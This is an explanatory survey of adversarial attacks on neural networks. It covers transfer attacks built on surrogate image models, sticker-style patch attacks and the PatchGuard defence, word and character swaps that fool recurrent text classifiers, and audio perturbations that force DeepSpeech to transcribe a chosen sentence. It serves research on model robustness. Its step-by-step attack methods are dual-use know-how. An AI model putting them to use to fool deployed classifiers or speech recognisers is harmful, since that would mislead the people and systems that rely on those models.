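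Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections preserve low-level features, which vary less between networks. If so, the method gives up some alignment with the surrogate's gradient to align better with other networks' gradients. They also argue that more skip connections make a better surrogate. DenseNet-201, which has about thirty times as many as ResNet-152, did better. But with the ordinary gradient, ResNets of 18 to 101 layers all scored between 22.8% and 24.4%, and DenseNets differ from ResNets in other ways too.

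Knowing something about the target may still help an attacker choose a surrogate. Shallow surrogates worked better against VGG-19, which is fairly shallow, and deep ones worked better against deeper targets. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because their architectures are similar.

*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other designs. A transformer block has two branches in sequence, an attention layer and a small fully connected network. Each has its own skip connection, so the attacker shrinks the gradients through both branches. An Inception block has no skip connections but sends its input along four parallel paths with one, one, two and three convolutional layers. The attacker multiplies their gradients by $\gamma$, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma^3$, which gives the shorter paths more weight.

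With $\gamma = 0.6$, the success rate against VGG-16 rose from 45.0% to 58.7% for a ResNet-50 surrogate and from 29.7% to 45.4% for Inception-v3. For a vision transformer it rose only from 16.3% to 21.0%. The paper also proves that, in a model with two inputs and a single residual block, some $\gamma$ below 1 points the attack away from the training data at least as well as $\gamma = 1$ does. The proof does not explain the results on deep networks, which are far more complex than this model.

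### Activations and pooling

ReLU passes a gradient back through units whose input is positive and blocks it at the others. A unit with an input of −0.01 therefore contributes nothing to the exact gradient, although a tiny change to the image might switch it on. Another network trained on the same task will have different units switched off, so this pattern is a likely source of mismatch between surrogate and target.

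In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) started from the older idea that attacks transfer because networks behave almost linearly. If so, attacks made on a more linear surrogate should transfer better. They removed every ReLU from the last two groups of layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This raised an iterated attack's success rate against a wide ResNet from 64.3% to 76.7%, but lowered a single-step attack's from 39.5% to 28.7%. Removing the ReLUs had also made the surrogate less accurate, and a network that classifies badly has gradients unlike the target's.

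Linear backpropagation (LinBP) keeps the ReLUs on the forward pass but skips them in the later layers on the backward pass. The surrogate classifies as well as before and needs no retraining. The success rate against the wide ResNet rose to 91.6% for the iterated attack and 55.6% for the single-step attack.

A residual block needs an extra correction. Ignoring the ReLU inside a branch makes the branch's gradient larger, which would drown out the skip connection. Guo and colleagues therefore scale the branch back to its original size:

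$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|_2},$$

where $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ are the branch's weights and $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.05, LinBP raised the average success rate on five other ImageNet networks from 38.6% to 75.5%. The Skip Gradient Method reached 52.1% in the same test.

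LinBP resembles the substitutes that Athalye and colleagues used on the backward pass to get past defences. They replaced a true gradient that was useless, while LinBP replaces one that works but is too specific to one network, or accurate only very close to the original image. This inaccuracy farther from the image can matter even on the surrogate, VGG-19, where LinBP raised the success of a single-step attack from 66.7% to 92.5%.

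Max-pooling blocks gradients too, since only the largest value in each window receives any. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, tested whether this blocking hurts transfer. When they randomly set more gradient entries in ResNet-50 to zero, attacks succeeded less often on other networks. Replacing zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones raised the success rate, which was highest when they replaced all of them, as LinBP does. For max-pooling, replacing about 30% of the zeros worked better than replacing them all.

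Their Backward Propagation Attack, or BPA, uses smoother substitutes. For ReLU it uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape:

$$\sigma(z)\big(1+z(1-\sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is 0.93 at $z=1$, 0.5 at zero and 0.07 at $z=-1$, whereas the ReLU derivative jumps from 1 to 0 as $z$ falls below zero. For max-pooling, BPA divides the gradient among the values $v$ in a window in proportion to $e^{tv}$. If a window holds 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the exact rule gives the whole gradient to the first value. With $t=10$, the first gets 73%, the second 27%, and the other two almost nothing, so the gradient also reflects a value that was nearly the largest and might well be the largest in another network.

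The table gives average success rates for projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Three of the nine targets used a form of adversarial training.

| Backward pass | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 26.3% |
| LinBP | 29.3% |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 21.7% |
| BPA, ReLU only | 31.0% |
| BPA, both | 37.1% |
| BPA with the Skip Gradient Method | 44.5% |

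ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, yet smoothing it added 4 points alone and 6 on top of the ReLU change. In the last row, correcting for both skip connections and blocked gradients works better than correcting for either alone, which suggests that they are partly separate sources of mismatch.

BPA also helped when the attacker wanted a particular label, raising the success rate from 4.5% to 23.8% on a DenseNet and from 0.5% to 8.8% on Inception-v3. The success rate stayed below 3% against the three adversarially trained targets.

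Like the Skip Gradient Method, LinBP and BPA exploit only the surrogate's design. They may make it less important for the surrogate's activation function to match the target's, because the gradient no longer follows the surrogate's function exactly. Neither paper tests this.

### Intermediate layers

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position. An attacker can try to disturb the feature maps partway through the surrogate instead of trying to change its final score. Networks with different final layers may still compute similar features earlier on, so damage to those features is more likely to carry over to another network. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) traces the approach to work from 2018 that maximised the distance between the feature maps of the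 original and altered images.

Distance alone says nothing about direction. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the direction from an ordinary adversarial example $x'$. If $F_l$ is the output of layer $l$, they look for a new image $x''$ within the same budget that maximises

$$\big(F_l(x'')-F_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(F_l(x')-F_l(x)\big).$$

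Suppose the first attack changed two features by 3 and 4. A new change of 6 and 8 scores 50, while a change of 10 and 0 scores 30, although both have length 10. The budget limits the change to the pixels but not to the layer's features, so the attacker can often change the features more without making the perturbation more visible.

The attacker still has to choose which layer to attack, and can do so using only the surrogate. Huang and colleagues attacked each layer in turn and plotted how much each attack enlarged the disturbance at every layer of the network. Some of these curves had a peak, and the latest attacked layer whose curve had one was usually the best choice or close to it. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this rule gave the fifth of seven candidate layers, which was also the best layer against all three other networks they tested. Attacking that layer reduced GoogLeNet's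 accuracy to 37.7%, compared with 45.1% under the original momentum attack.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) found that attacks on the middle layers of an Inception surrogate transferred better than attacks on the early or late ones. Late layers have more abstract features, but attacks on them fitted the surrogate too closely.

Even in a good layer, some features matter to most networks and others only to the surrogate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, separate them by deleting random pixels from the image many times and averaging the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the feature maps. Features tied to the object should keep a consistent gradient across the damaged copies, while the gradients of incidental features should mostly cancel. With these averages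 as weights $\bar\Delta$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum \bar\Delta \odot F_l(x'),$$

which weakens the features that support the correct label and strengthens those that count against it.

The weights raised the success rate considerably. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a momentum attack on the final score fooled VGG-16 38.6% of the time. Enlarging the feature distance without weights did no better, at 38.5%, while the weighted attack reached 71.4%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, the same three attacks succeeded 57.2%, 64.5% and 85.3% of the time.

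### The same methods on many targets

The papers used different surrogates, budgets and competitors, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark tested all of these methods except the generalised skip method under the same conditions, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the table below, two more recent feature-level attacks, BFA and P2FA, follow the feature-importance attack just described. BFA uses intermediate images from an attack to distinguish features specific to the surrogate from those shared with other models. P2FA disturbs the important features directly, then searches for pixels that produce the disturbed features. The last row shows an attack designed for transformers, which used the vision transformer ViT as its surrogate.

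| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin (transformer) | Adversarially trained | Denoiser | Diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack only | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| LinBP | 87.7 | 47.5 | 18.9 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| BPA | 96.9 | 84.9 | 41.4 | 65.3 | 43.9 | 76.3 | 29.4 |
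| Feature importance | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 44.6 | 78.0 | 26.0 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 83.2 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 22.2 |
| Transformer attack, made on ViT | 87.0 | 56.2 | 99.9 | 8.4 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

The entries are percentages of images misclassified. All the methods that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate helped against the other two convolutional networks, but the early ones helped much less against ViT. The Skip Gradient Method and LinBP each added only about 4 points against ViT, and the feature-importance attack did slightly worse than the momentum attack it was meant to improve. The feature-importance attack also gained only 3 points on Inception-v3, far less than in its original paper, so it may depend heavily on the surrogate and the chosen layer.

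Most of the adversarially trained target's many errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. Even a plain iterated attack scored 39.7%, and the adversarially trained networks that Awad and colleagues tested made roughly as many errors on unaltered images. If so, fitting the attack to ResNet-50's parts gained at most a few points. The denoiser, a network that tries to clean the image before classification, was much easier to defeat. The diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the image and removes it with an image generator, resisted the attack better.

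Retraining the surrogate worked better against defended targets than adjusting its backward pass. One method in the benchmark fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data. It scored 70.8% on the adversarially trained network and 75.3% on both the diffusion purifier and ViT.

The transformer attack is closely fitted to one design, ViT. It concentrates on the image patches to which ViT's attention layers respond and disturbs the internal codes for those patches. It fooled ViT itself 99.9% of the time but Swin, another vision transformer, only 8.4% of the time. A plain iterated attack made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled Swin more often, 15.7% of the time. Conversely, an attacker cannot apply BPA directly to a transformer surrogate that has neither ReLU nor max-pooling.

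*Latent Transfer Attack*, by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), also reports a gap between convolutional and transformer targets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, P2FA fooled ResNet-50 86.6% of the time and ViT 15.2%. Shaar and colleagues attribute such gaps to attacks that overfit the features and gradients of convolutional networks. Their own attack alters the compressed code that an image generator uses to rebuild the picture, which tends to produce smooth, low-frequency changes. With the same surrogate, it fooled ViT 93.7% of the time.

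An attack built on a convolutional surrogate can therefore still fool transformers, which fits the earlier finding that low-frequency changes hurt transformers more than convolutional networks. However, the comparison somewhat favours the new attack because it only penalises changes beyond 16/255 instead of forbidding them, so some pixels may exceed the limit that applies to the other attacks.

### Receptive fields and visible patches

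A patch attack changes a small region as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. A person can see the patch, which might be a printed sticker. If $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

and the attacker optimises the patch $p$ with the same gradients as before. *PatchGuard* (2020) traces the weakness of convolutional networks to two features of their design: large receptive fields and an insecure way of combining features.

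A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3-by-3 filters, the field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. Layers that move their filters several pixels at a time make the field grow much faster, so the fields of units near the end of a deep network may cover most of the image. A small patch can then affect almost all of those units.

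The network usually averages the final features over all positions, and nothing limits how large a feature can be at any one position. Suppose the last layer has 7 by 7 positions, and the correct class leads a wrong one by 2 points at each. If a patch puts the wrong class 200 points ahead at a single position, the correct class's average lead becomes $(48\times 2-200)/49 \approx -2.1$, so the wrong class scores higher. A patch that reaches all 49 positions only has to reduce the lead at each by a little over 2 points.

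Smaller receptive fields limit how many positions the patch can reach. If the patch is $a$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring fields start $s$ pixels apart, the patch touches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{a+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions in each direction. Take a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch, and fields 17 pixels wide that start 8 pixels apart. The network has 26 by 26 positions, and the patch can reach at most 6 by 6 of them, or about 5%.

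That alone is not enough protection. If each of the 640 clean positions favours the correct class by 2 points and each of the 36 corrupted ones favours the wrong class by 100, the average still favours the wrong class by 3.4 points. PatchGuard therefore adds a second step that looks for a suspicious cluster of features and masks it before combining the rest. Masking the 36 corrupted positions here leaves only the 640 that favour the correct class.

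The patch can corrupt only a limited block of features, so the defender can sometimes prove that no patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image, will change the label. PatchGuard achieved the best provable accuracy of its time on ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. However, its network is limited to small windows and cannot easily use an object's overall shape, which may make it less accurate on ordinary images.

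The attacker benefits from the target's design here because the patch works by dominating the target's average. An attacker who knew that a network used small receptive fields and masking would expect an ordinary patch to be likely to fail. For images covered by the proof, even knowing the weights would not help unless the attacker used a larger patch or a different kind of perturbation.

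## How does an attacker compute a change to a recurrent network's input?

A convolutional image classifier has no loops, so a gradient attack can apply the chain rule directly from the output back to the input and then change each pixel by a tiny amount. A recurrent text classifier complicates both steps. It feeds its hidden state back into the same cell at every step, and its input consists of words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The second problem is harder to solve than the first.

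### Unfolding the loop

The hidden state at step $t$ is $h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, and substituting this formula into itself removes the loop. For a sequence of three elements,

$$h_3 = \phi\Big(W\,\phi\big(W\,\phi(W h_0 + U x_1 + b) + U x_2 + b\big) + U x_3 + b\Big).$$

This is an ordinary three-layer network, except that every layer has the same weights and takes in one new element. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used this technique, called unfolding, to extend their Jacobian-based attack to recurrent networks. To unfold a network, an attacker needs to know the cell's design and the input's length, but not the weights.

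Let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix of slopes of $\phi$ at step $t$. A small change in $h_{t-1}$ reaches $h_t$ multiplied by $D_t W$. A change in an early element $x_i$ enters the hidden state through $D_i U$ and then passes through every later step, so

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} = (D_T W)(D_{T-1} W)\cdots(D_{i+1} W)\, D_i U.$$

If the network produces an output $y_j = V h_j + c$ at each step, the Jacobian entry $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is $V$ times the same product with $T$ replaced by $j$. It is zero when $i > j$, because $x_i$ enters the network after step $j$. One pass of backpropagation along the unfolded chain gives the rates for all the elements.

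The size of the product depends strongly on its length. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, $W$ is a single weight $w$, and $\phi$ is tanh, whose slope is close to 1 near zero. If $w = 0.5$, ten steps leave $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, of the original effect. If $w = 1.2$, ten steps multiply the effect by about 6 while the hidden state stays near zero. That growth cannot continue for long, because tanh flattens out. At a hidden state of 0.8, its slope is only 0.36, so each step multiplies the effect by 0.43, and ten steps leave about 0.0002 of it.

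An attacker may therefore compute an exact gradient and find that it is near zero for the early words. This means that tiny changes to those words hardly affect the output. But replacing a word is a large change and may push the cell out of the flat region, so a word with a near-zero gradient may still be a good target.

An early word's effect also depends on how the network combines its hidden states. With the same weight of 0.5 and a text of eleven words, a classifier that uses only the final state leaves the first word with about 0.001 of its original effect. If the classifier averages all eleven states, the first word's effect is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots)/11$, or about 0.18, which is nearly 200 times as large. An attacker who knows which design the target uses has a good idea of where to make changes, even without knowing the weights. Roy and colleagues' flow predictor used only the final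 state, and the attacks on it fit this pattern.

### What the gates of an LSTM change

An LSTM keeps a separate memory $c_t$ and updates it mostly by addition:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell computes from the current element and the previous hidden state. Along the direct route from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, each step multiplies a change by $f_t$ instead of $D_t W$. After ten steps, 0.9 of the effect remains if $f_t$ stays at 0.99, and 0.001 remains, as before, if it stays at 0.5. The direct route resembles a skip connection, except that the network computes at each step how much of the change passes through.

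This design makes the network easier to train on long sequences and also gives the attacker a usable gradient for words far from the end. The gates depend on the input, so later words affect how long an earlier word's influence lasts, and a suitable input may overwrite the memory. The full Jacobian includes these routes through the gates as well as the direct one.

### From a direction to a word

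Once the attacker has unfolded the network, the fast gradient sign method works on any recurrent network with continuous inputs, such as sensor readings. A text classifier represents each word by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The gradient shows how to change those numbers, but almost no list of numbers corresponds to a word, so attacking text takes another step.

An attacker can change a word's embedding the way they would change an image's pixels, then substitute the real word with the nearest embedding. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested three such attacks on two recurrent classifiers and one convolutional one. The attacks lowered accuracy, but mostly by making the reviews incoherent.

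Papernot and colleagues instead searched the dictionary for a word that lay in the right direction. Let $J_i$ be the rates at which the score of the current label changes with the embedding of word $i$. The replacement is

$$\arg\min_{z \in \text{dictionary}} \big\|\, \text{sign}(x_i - z) - \text{sign}(J_i) \,\big\|.$$

A good replacement has a smaller number than the original word where $J_i$ is positive and a larger one where $J_i$ is negative, because both changes lower the score of the current label. The attacker replaces words one at a time this way until the label changes.

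The attack targeted an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The LSTM had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, and averaged its states over the review. The attack made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one negative review, the attack replaced the opening "I" to give "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

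The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure could change any number of words. The number of changes is more informative, but it comes from reviews the network had trained on. The network classified all of those correctly before the attack but only 78% of new reviews, so it had partly memorised its training data. Papernot and colleagues also didn't check whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, and they left grammar to future work. The number of changes also varies with the set-up. When Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) compared Papernot's method with their own on IMDB film reviews, in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Papernot's method had to change an average of 51.25 words per review.

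In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network that produced a sequence instead of a label. Each input had ten steps of five numbers, and each output had ten steps of three. Both were random, except that some outputs depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To alter only one output step, the attacker looks for inputs with a large Jacobian entry for that step and small entries for the others. In the example they show, substantial changes at input steps 4 and 6 altered the output at steps 5 and 8, which matches the delays built into the data. They give no success rate, so the example only illustrates the method. An attacker would have to develop it much further to make a network output a chosen sentence.

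### Scoring every swap at once

The sign rule does not account for how strongly each coordinate affects the loss. Suppose the loss changes at rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 with three coordinates of a word's embedding. An attacker following the rule would choose a replacement that raises the first two by 1 and lowers the third by 1 over the opposite replacement, because it moves two of the three coordinates in the direction that increases the loss. But this choice lowers the loss by 1.8, while the opposite replacement would raise it by 1.8.

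Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, correct this by estimating the change in loss itself. They write each character or word as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of that symbol and zeros elsewhere. Swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ at position $i$ subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another, so to first order the loss changes by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

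For words, this equals $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. One forward and one backward pass give the score of every possible swap. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single swaps, so testing them one by one would take 13,800 forward passes.

The estimate is approximate because a swap is not a small step. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each swap and use a beam search, which keeps several of the best partly altered texts at each stage instead of one. They treat inserting or deleting a character as a series of swaps that shifts the rest of the word along.

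HotFlip tests its attack on a news classifier that applies convolutions to the characters of each word and passes the results to a two-layer LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters. More than 90% of the attacks made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. An attacker who could only query the classifier with random character changes did much worse. The classifier combines convolution and recurrence, so the result doesn't show which of the two made it vulnerable.

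Misspellings are useful to an attacker because readers can usually tell which word was meant. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to sort the texts by topic, median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions. Swapping whole words is riskier because it can change the correct label as well as the predicted one, as when "bad" replaces "good". In an attack on a convolutional classifier of film reviews, they allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and an embedding similar to the original word's, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". With these limits, one or two swaps changed the predicted label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the network had classified correctly.

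### Does the altered text keep its meaning?

Later attacks that used synonyms succeeded much more often. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs no gradient. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the target's score changes, then replaces the most important words with synonyms that fit the grammar and keep the sentence's overall embedding similar. On IMDB reviews, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words, and a convolutional network's from 89.2% to 0% by changing 3.5%. The accuracy of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, was still 13.6% after the attack.

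Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels matched 92% of the time. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test, asking people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack on an LSTM averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

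The right test depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a hostile review to be classified as friendly needs readers to see that it is hostile, but doesn't need every detail to survive. On that weaker test, Jin and colleagues' 92% is reassuring, although Xu and colleagues found that the attacks they examined often succeeded by changing the sentiment itself. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the usual success rate "fundamentally flawed" as a measure of an attack. High success rates for word substitution should therefore count as upper limits.

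### What it is worth to know that a text classifier is recurrent

Neither type of network is consistently easier to attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests on short restaurant reviews, a single HotFlip word swap lowered accuracy by 13 points for a convolutional network and by about 4 points for two bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text in both directions. TextFooler lowered the LSTMs' accuracy more, to 71% and 74%, while the convolutional network stayed at about 87% however they adjusted the attack.

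The choice of surrogate matters more for an attacker without the weights. Jin and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's examples transferred between their models. The LSTM correctly classified 89.8% of the unaltered IMDB reviews, 84.9% of the examples made for the convolutional network and 85.1% of those made for BERT, so few of the examples transferred. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just across the target's decision boundary and often on the correct side of another model's.

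Those tests didn't use a second LSTM as a surrogate, so they can't show how much a matching one would help. Jin and colleagues' other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, comes closer because two of its three models, InferSent and ESIM, are recurrent. A recurrent surrogate worked better than BERT against InferSent, but worse against ESIM. InferSent's accuracy was 49% on examples made on ESIM and 58% on those made on BERT, while ESIM's was 63% on examples made on InferSent and 55% on those made on BERT.

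In a much larger comparison with clearer results, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 models and tested adversarial examples made for one model on the others (*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*). The attack replaced words with synonyms. The table gives the average percentage of transferred examples that each type of target model misclassified on a news dataset.

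| Surrogate | LSTM target | Bidirectional LSTM target | Convolutional target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT-type | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Against an LSTM, an LSTM surrogate did about 10 points better than a convolutional one. An attacker who knew only that the target was recurrent, and happened to pick a bidirectional LSTM, would have gained about 4 points. Matching the surrogate's type to the target's helped most against BERT-type models, where it roughly doubled the misclassification rate.

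Yuan and colleagues also started from surrogates with the same settings as the target and changed one setting at a time. Changing the type of network lowered transfer by 20 points on average. Changing the tokenisation, meaning whether the model reads characters, parts of words or whole words, lowered it by 29. Changing the embeddings lowered it by 9 points, and changing the depth by 7. The four changes ranked in the same order on film reviews. With a second attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, none of the changes lowered transfer by more than 5 points on either dataset. Knowing which units a text model reads therefore seems to help an attacker more than knowing whether the model is recurrent, but how much either helps depends heavily on the attack.

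An attacker who has the training data can often fool a recurrent network without knowing its architecture, because some of the network's weakness comes from that data. Yuan and colleagues counted how often each word occurred with each label in the training data, then replaced words with synonyms typical of the wrong label. In a positive film review, for example, "brilliant" became "brainy", which had appeared only in negative reviews. With up to 30% of the words open to change, this method fooled LSTMs on 45% of news items and 87% of film reviews. Replacement rules from an ensemble of six networks raised the rates to 76% and 95%, and neither method required querying the target.

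Rosenberg and colleagues attacked models that process program behaviour rather than ordinary language. They trained the models to tell malicious programs from harmless ones by the sequence of requests the programs make to the operating system. With a small GRU as the surrogate throughout, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a GRU of a different size, 99.99% against an LSTM and 93.5% against a bidirectional LSTM. It also succeeded 100% of the time against a convolutional network, 99.4% against a random forest (a collection of decision trees, not a neural network) and about 70% against two linear classifiers.

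A recurrent surrogate thus worked as well against a convolutional target as against a recurrent one. However, the attacker could keep trying against the target until its output changed, which raises every success rate and hides differences between surrogates. These rates are therefore not comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues, who tested each finished example once.

The most recent results further reduce the value of knowing the network's type. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacked an LSTM using an ensemble of three BERT-type models and one convolutional network, so no surrogate was recurrent. The method weights the surrogates in several different ways to produce varied altered texts. For each text, it replaces more words than the limit allows, then undoes the replacements that matter least. Finally, it selects ten candidates that still fool the ensemble on average after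 further small changes. The attack counts as a success if any of the ten fools the target.

Against the LSTM, it succeeded on 63% of news items, 79% of short film reviews, 94% of Yelp reviews and 99.5% of IMDB reviews. An earlier ensemble attack had success rates of 6% to 47% on the same four datasets. A similar ensemble that did include an LSTM also worked against much larger language models. For instance, GPT-3.5 misclassified 64% of the altered Yelp reviews and 32% of the altered news items. All these attacks replace words with synonyms, so the doubts about whether the altered text keeps its meaning apply to them too.

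A recurrent surrogate could hardly have improved the attack on the LSTM for long reviews, but 37% of the attacks on news items failed. Adding a separately trained LSTM to the ensemble would show how many of those failures came from the lack of a recurrent surrogate.

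## How can an attacker choose the sentence a recurrent network outputs?

An attacker who has the weights of a recurrent speech recogniser can make it transcribe almost any recording as almost any sentence, but knowing only the architecture usually isn't enough, even if the attacker trains a copy of the network. Choosing a sentence is much harder than choosing a label because there are so many possible sentences. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, count about $10^{26}$ sequences of five English words.

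### Adding up the alignments

A classifier has a score for every label, so an attacker can raise the score of the label they want, but a speech recogniser has no such list of scores for sentences. DeepSpeech, an LSTM recogniser that many attack papers use, divides each second of sound into 50 short frames and outputs a set of character probabilities for each frame. An attacker who wants the output "cat" could choose which frames should be "c", which "a" and which "t", but a huge number of arrangements would produce the same word.

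Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method that trains DeepSpeech, takes all of these arrangements into account. It adds a blank to the alphabet and turns a row of frame labels into text in two steps, first merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. The row "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's apart. Any row that reduces to a phrase $p$ is an alignment of that phrase. If $y^i_c$ is the probability of label $c$ in frame $i$, the phrase has probability

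$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ reduces to } p}\ \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

and the CTC loss is $-\log \Pr(p \mid x)$.

Suppose there are two frames and the only labels are "a" and blank. The probability of "a" is 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. Three rows reduce to "a": "a, a" with probability 0.3, "a, blank" with 0.3, and "blank, a" with 0.2. The output "a" therefore has probability 0.8, and the empty output has 0.2. Raising the probability of "a" by 0.01 in the first frame adds 0.005 to the total, and the same change in the second frame adds 0.004, so the attacker can use the gradient to find where a change helps most.

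One second of audio has about 23 million alignments that spell "cat". The usual algorithm adds up their probabilities without listing them. It moves through the frames and, for each position in the target phrase, keeps the total probability of having spelled the phrase up to that point. An attacker can then backpropagate the resulting loss through the unfolded network to the audio.

How the recogniser turns its probabilities into text also matters to an attacker. A greedy decoder takes the most likely label in each frame. If "a" had probability 0.4 in both frames, it would choose two blanks and output nothing, although "a" has a total probability of 0.64. A beam-search decoder compares several candidates and combines their alignments, so it would output "a".

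### Any sentence from DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the CTC loss to attack Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. For a recording $x$ and a target sentence $t$, they solved

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The constraint limits how loud the perturbation is relative to the recording:

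$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

At −20 decibels (dB) the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Carlini and Wagner started with a loose limit $\tau$ on the perturbation's loudness, lowered $\tau$ whenever they found a perturbation that worked, and stopped when they could find no quieter one.

They took 100 recordings of speech and tried to turn each into ten randomly chosen wrong sentences. They counted only exact matches as successes, and every attempt succeeded. The average distortion was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's, though some perturbations were as loud as −15 dB. Each extra character in the target added roughly 0.1 dB. The attack could also make DeepSpeech output 50 characters per second, its maximum, at −18 dB, and transcribe classical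 music as speech at −20 dB. Silence was the easiest target, and perturbations below −45 dB were enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing.

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation, because it keeps making every character more certain. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", only the last character needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment from a first successful attack and ran a second one with a loss that, for each frame, is

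$$\max\Big(\max_{c \ne \pi_i} y^i_c - y^i_{\pi_i},\ 0\Big).$$

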